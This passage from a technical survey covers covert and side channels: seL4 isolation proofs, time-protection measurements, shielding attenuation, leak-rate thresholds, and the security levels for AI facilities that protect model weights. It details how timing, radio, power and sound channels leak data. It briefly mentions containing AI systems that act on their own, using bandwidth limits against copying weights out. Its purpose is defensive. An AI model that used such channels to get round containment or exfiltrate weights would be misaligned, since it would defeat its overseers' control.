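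The work exposed possible leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when a program gives up the last permission to use it, so giving up a permission can reveal what other partitions hold. The team closed this channel by requiring an extra copy of each permission that crosses between partitions, stored where no program can reach it. Whoever configures the system must also turn off every interrupt except the timer and stop devices from accessing memory directly.

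The seL4 proof does not cover detailed timing. A partition can overrun its turn by making a request just before the end, because the kernel may finish the request before it switches. The next partition then starts late and can measure the delay. Programs also leave traces in shared caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Another gap is hardware that the kernel doesn't handle. If engineers moved seL4 to a chip with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, one program could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still hold.

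### Time protection

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, added defences against timing channels to an experimental version of seL4. In a typical attack, the receiver fills a cache with its own data and waits while the sender runs. The receiver then times how long it takes to read the data back, and slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used. The modified kernel has five main defences:

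- It clears the caches and other short-term state inside the processor core whenever it switches partitions.
- It divides the larger caches. Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of a large cache, which determine the page's *colour*, so the kernel gives each partition pages of different colours.
- It gives each partition its own copy of the kernel, because requests to a shared kernel also leave traces in the cache.
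- It makes every switch take the same time, since clearing a cache takes longer if the cache holds more modified data.
- It blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions, so a sender cannot set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn.

Ge and colleagues measured the leak through each channel as the average information the receiver gains per use. Even a closed channel can appear to leak a little by chance. To estimate this chance level, they randomly shuffled the receiver's measurements, which destroys any real connection with the sender, and recalculated the leak. A result above the chance level is evidence of a real leak. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a bit per use.

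| Channel | Processor | Unprotected | Protected | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level 2 cache | Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Shared kernel code | Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Level 1 data cache | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Time taken to clear caches | Arm | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

The leak through the level 2 cache clearly remained. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data the processor will need next. Switching the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, compared with a chance level of 4.1.

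The result for shared kernel code is also above the chance level, but Ge and colleagues treat anything below one thousandth of a bit as closed or negligible. That threshold seems generous, because the sender could use the channel once every two milliseconds, and 0.6 thousandths of a bit per use comes to 0.3 bits a second. With ideal coding, a 256-bit key would leak in about 14 minutes. Without protection, the same channel carried 395 bits a second and would have leaked the key in under a second.

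The Arm measurements were noisier. The leak through cache-clearing time was below the chance level, but that level was 237.2 thousandths, so this is much weaker evidence of a closed channel than the level 1 result on Intel.

The protection has fairly low overhead. Switching partitions on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds with protection, 0.18 without it, and 271 if the kernel cleared every cache completely. In tests on four programs that each shared a core with an attacker, the effect ranged from a 5.5% slowdown to a 5.8% speed-up. Some programs ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

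These results apply only if one partition runs at a time. Programs on different cores can signal to each other by varying their use of the shared connection to memory. Ge and colleagues left this channel out because the hardware had no way to close it.

### Proving time protection

A proof about timing might seem to require an exact account of how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers don't publish. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that it needs only a list of what the time depends on. Let m be the hidden hardware state that affects a partition's next step, such as the contents of its caches. The clock then advances by

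new time = old time + g(m),

where g is some fixed but unknown function. If m is the same whatever another partition's secret is, then g(m) is the same too. The proof therefore has to show only that the kernel keeps m free of other partitions' secrets, which is the kind of claim researchers had already proved for seL4.

The argument assumes that the processor provides ways to clear or divide its hidden state, that these work correctly, and that they cover all the state that affects timing. The last assumption requires a complete list of that state, much as Lampson's approach required a complete list of channels, but here the processor's designers have to complete it.

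Buckley and colleagues turned the argument into a conditional theorem and checked it in Isabelle. If a kernel's ordinary security proof holds and the hardware meets certain requirements, the kernel has time protection as long as it touches only the current partition's memory and switches partitions correctly. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so the theorem covers every possible sequence of accesses to the addresses that might be touched.

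The hardware requirements are more detailed than the original three assumptions. The processor needs an instruction that clears everything inside the core, larger caches that software can divide, and a way to wait until a fixed time. Engineers must know the longest time each clearing operation can take, and that time may depend only on the state inside the core. An open-source processor has a clearing instruction called fence.t, which added 0.4% to the size of the chip. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted it in *fence.t.s* for a faster and more complicated processor, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

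Trying to write the proof revealed a mistake in the 2018 design. During each switch, its kernel reads all the data that the partitions still share, to put the cache into a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that this works only if the processor's rule for discarding old data is known, and that rule is rarely public. In later measurements reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), the same method still leaked when partitions shared a buffer too large for the relevant part of the cache. Copying the data between separate buffers closes the channel, but adds 19% to 34% overhead to each page transfer.

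Nobody has yet completed the proof for seL4 itself. The team's first approach caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, and Sison reported in September 2026 that a new approach was still in progress. Liang demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025). According to the project's website, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, complete time protection is impossible on current hardware, and partners plan to verify fence.t separately.

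Heiser and colleagues exclude power, temperature, sound and radiation from their aims, but Hertzbleed showed that power use can affect a processor's clock frequency, and so its timing. If heat from one partition's heavy calculations slows the next partition, temperature is part of m. No instruction can cool the chip the way one can clear a cache in microseconds. Fixing the clock frequency would probably remove this dependence, but would slow the processor somewhat.

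### Attenuation in decibels

Engineers describe how much a barrier weakens a signal in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀(power without the barrier / power with it).

Each 10 dB reduces the power by a factor of ten, so 60 dB reduces it by a factor of a million. Attenuations in dB add, so a 40 dB wall around a 20 dB case provides 60 dB if the two don't affect each other.

Suppose a program deliberately signals through a computer's radio emissions in a band one megahertz wide, and the signal has 100 times the power of the noise at an antenna ten metres away. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel of limited bandwidth gives a capacity of about 6.7 million bits a second, enough to copy a terabyte in two weeks. A 60 dB enclosure reduces the signal to a ten-thousandth of the noise, and the capacity falls to about 144 bits a second. At that rate, copying the terabyte takes more than 1,700 years,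 but copying a 256-bit key still takes only 1.8 seconds.

Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity is almost proportional to signal power, so each further 10 dB of shielding makes the leak ten times slower. With a 100 dB enclosure, leaking the key would take about five hours.

Reducing a side channel's power by 60 dB makes the signal's voltage 1,000 times smaller. If noise already dominated the signal, the observer then needs about a million times as many measurements, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the voltage.

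### What the physical measures leave open

A conducting sheet absorbs fast-changing fields much better than slow ones. One millimetre of copper absorbs about 130 dB at 1 megahertz but only about 1 dB at 50 hertz. An enclosure that stops radio may therefore let through the slowly changing magnetic field of a processor, which one air-gap experiment used to signal to a phone. Radio shielding may also do little against sound. In one case, a metal mesh had almost no effect on the whine of a laptop. Doors, air vents and cables also make openings in the enclosure. An attenuation figure is therefore meaningful only for a stated carrier and frequency range, and only while the enclosure is in the condition in which it was tested.

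Distance also weakens a signal. In open air and well away from the source, a receiver ten times farther away gets 20 dB less power. In the example with the 60 dB enclosure, moving the antenna from 10 metres to 100 would reduce the leak to 1.4 bits a second, and leaking the key would take three minutes. An antenna that collects 100 times as much power would cancel this reduction. The rule does not hold along wires, which is how the CIA could read a cipher machine from a quarter of a mile down the line. Distance also helps only if receivers are kept away, which the builders of the US embassy in Moscow evidently failed to do.

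A power filter lets through the 50- or 60-hertz mains current and blocks faster changes, but it still has to deliver as much power as the computer uses. If a program calculates for ten seconds and then rests for ten, the building's meter can therefore show the pattern. A battery can hide slow changes for as long as its charge lasts. Alternatively, a second load could use whatever power the computer doesn't need, keeping the total constant, much as Lampson suggested that a supervisor add pointless disk accesses. The system would then always draw the maximum power, and any mismatch between the two loads would remain visible.

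Added noise only delays a leak, as with the faulty power meter. In an example from Proctor and Neumann, a channel that sends one bit about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong, can convey the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence after about five hours. The noise must also be hard to separate from the signal. If it comes from a loudspeaker across the room, an observer with two microphones can partly subtract it.

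### Thresholds for slow leaks

Evaluators who could not require developers to close every channel limited the leak rate instead. Under the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, 100 bits a second was a high rate, and rates below one bit a second were acceptable in most settings. Millen explains that 100 bits a second was the speed of many terminals, a term the book used for teletype machines.

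The limits depended on the certification class a developer wanted. According to Proctor and Neumann, class B1 had none. For class B2, developers had to search for storage channels, avoid any faster than one bit a second, and be able to record the use of any faster than a tenth of a bit a second. Class B3 applied the same rules to timing channels, and class A1 also required formal methods in the search. Millen remembers these rules as guidelines that kept changing, and says there were never any requirements.

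Fuzzy time slows a timing channel by adding random errors to the clock, though this also deprives legitimate programs of accurate time. In the earlier disk example, Low learned a bit by distinguishing a 4-millisecond delay from a 12-millisecond one. If the clock were typically wrong by 80 milliseconds, a single reading would reveal very little, and Low would need hundreds of repetitions per bit.

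The NRL Data Pump, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, limits a channel that reliable communication creates. Suppose a less secret system, Low, may send messages to a more secret one, High, but not receive any. Low still needs an acknowledgement to know that each message has arrived. If High sent the acknowledgements directly, it could signal to Low by replying quickly for a 1 and slowly for a 0. The pump sits between the two systems, stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows High's recent response times, so that Low doesn't fill the pump's memory. High can still influence the delays, but only through this average, so the channel remains open but is slower and noisier.

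Millen also describes a cruder method, a setting that adds a fixed number of milliseconds to every request to the operating system. If a channel needs ten requests per bit, adding 100 milliseconds to each limits the channel to one bit a second. The delay also slows every other program that makes requests.

Millen objects to all such thresholds because the most valuable secret on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key. The key leaks in under nine minutes at one bit a second, and in about 85 minutes at a tenth of a bit a second, which is slow enough that a B2 system didn't have to record it. For the leak to take more than a year, the rate would have to be below about 0.000016 bits a second.

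A threshold therefore makes sense only relative to the size of a secret and how long it must stay secret. If a computer changes its key every hour, a channel of 0.001 bits a second reveals at most 3.6 bits of each key on average. Proctor and Neumann accept slow channels where information, such as a tactical plan, stops being secret before it can leak. They add that a single bit, the answer to one crucial yes-or-no question, may be enough to do the damage.

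### Security levels for AI facilities

The weights of a large AI model contain far more data than a cryptographic key, so limits on leak rate protect them better. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for protecting weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops requirements for the highest level, which should plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. The standard assumes that these powers' expertise is years ahead of public research. Protection against emissions is hard to achieve under this assumption, because an enclosure that defeats every published attack could still fail against a better receiver or statistical method.

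Current designs for SL5 facilities follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on secure rooms, to protect against emissions. Which parts they follow depends on whether the main concern is theft or also includes sabotage and AI systems acting on their own. The designs also physically limit the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights, so that copying the weights out would be impractical even if other protections failed.

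For example, a connection limited to a million bits a second would take about three months to transfer a terabyte, which would give staff time to notice. The limit would not protect a cryptographic key, which could be sent in a fraction of a millisecond.

A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It notes that these are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. They can also be so short that a limit chosen to protect weights would not protect them. A 1,000-word explanation of a training method would cross the million-bit-per-second connection in about a twentieth of a second.

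### Writing out a qualified guarantee

With these measurements and proofs, an engineer could offer a limited guarantee: during any period of length T, a receiver no nearer than d learns at most b bits about a secret through the listed carriers. One way to calculate b is

b = b₀ + T × Σ (over listed carriers i) Wᵢ × log₂(1 + Sᵢ(d)/Nᵢ).

Here b₀ is the leakage through the system's permitted outputs, including their timing. For each carrier, Wᵢ is the bandwidth, Sᵢ(d) is the greatest signal power that a receiver at distance d could collect, and Nᵢ is the noise power.

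If the computer from the radio example is inside a 100 dB enclosure and the receiver is 100 metres away, the signal falls to a ten-billionth of the noise, so about 0.5 bits can leak by radio in an hour. If the power line and sound each add another 0.5 bits, and b₀ is zero, b is about 1.5 bits an hour.

| Term | Basis |
|---|---|
| b₀ | Proved from the code, assuming that the hardware behaves as specified |
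| Capacity formula | Proved for a certain kind of random noise, which somebody must check is present |
| Wᵢ and Sᵢ(d) | Measured on a particular installation, with assumptions about the best antenna and the strongest signal a program can make |
| Nᵢ | Measured, with an assumption about how much noise the best receiver could remove |
| d | Assumed, with guards and searches to support it |
| T | Chosen by the operator, for example by changing the key |
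| Completeness of the list | Assumed |

Adding up the carriers' leak rates also assumes that the noise in each carrier is independent. If the same disturbance affects the power line and the radio signal, an observer who records both can use one to reduce the noise in the other.

Even a correct b is only an average. A channel that reveals an entire 256-bit key once in 256 attempts, and nothing the rest of the time, leaks one bit per attempt on average. An operator who cannot tolerate that risk needs a stricter measure, such as a limit on how much the leak improves the observer's best guess. The guarantee also covers only outgoing information. Deterministic execution is a better defence against unmodelled inputs.

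Most of the terms can be somewhat wrong without ruining the guarantee. If the enclosure is 10 dB worse than the tests suggested, the radio leak is ten times larger, and an engineer can compensate with another 10 dB of shielding. But a carrier missing from the list adds an unknown amount to b, and extra radio shielding does nothing about a signal in the cooling water. Testing can show that a carrier belongs on the list, but a test that finds nothing rules out only signals the instruments could detect.

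A list of very broad categories is easier to complete. The design of BoMAI's box, for example, starts from the few ways physics allows information to cross space. But nobody can measure "all electromagnetic radiation" in one test. An engineer has to divide it into frequencies, cables and openings first, and can miss one.
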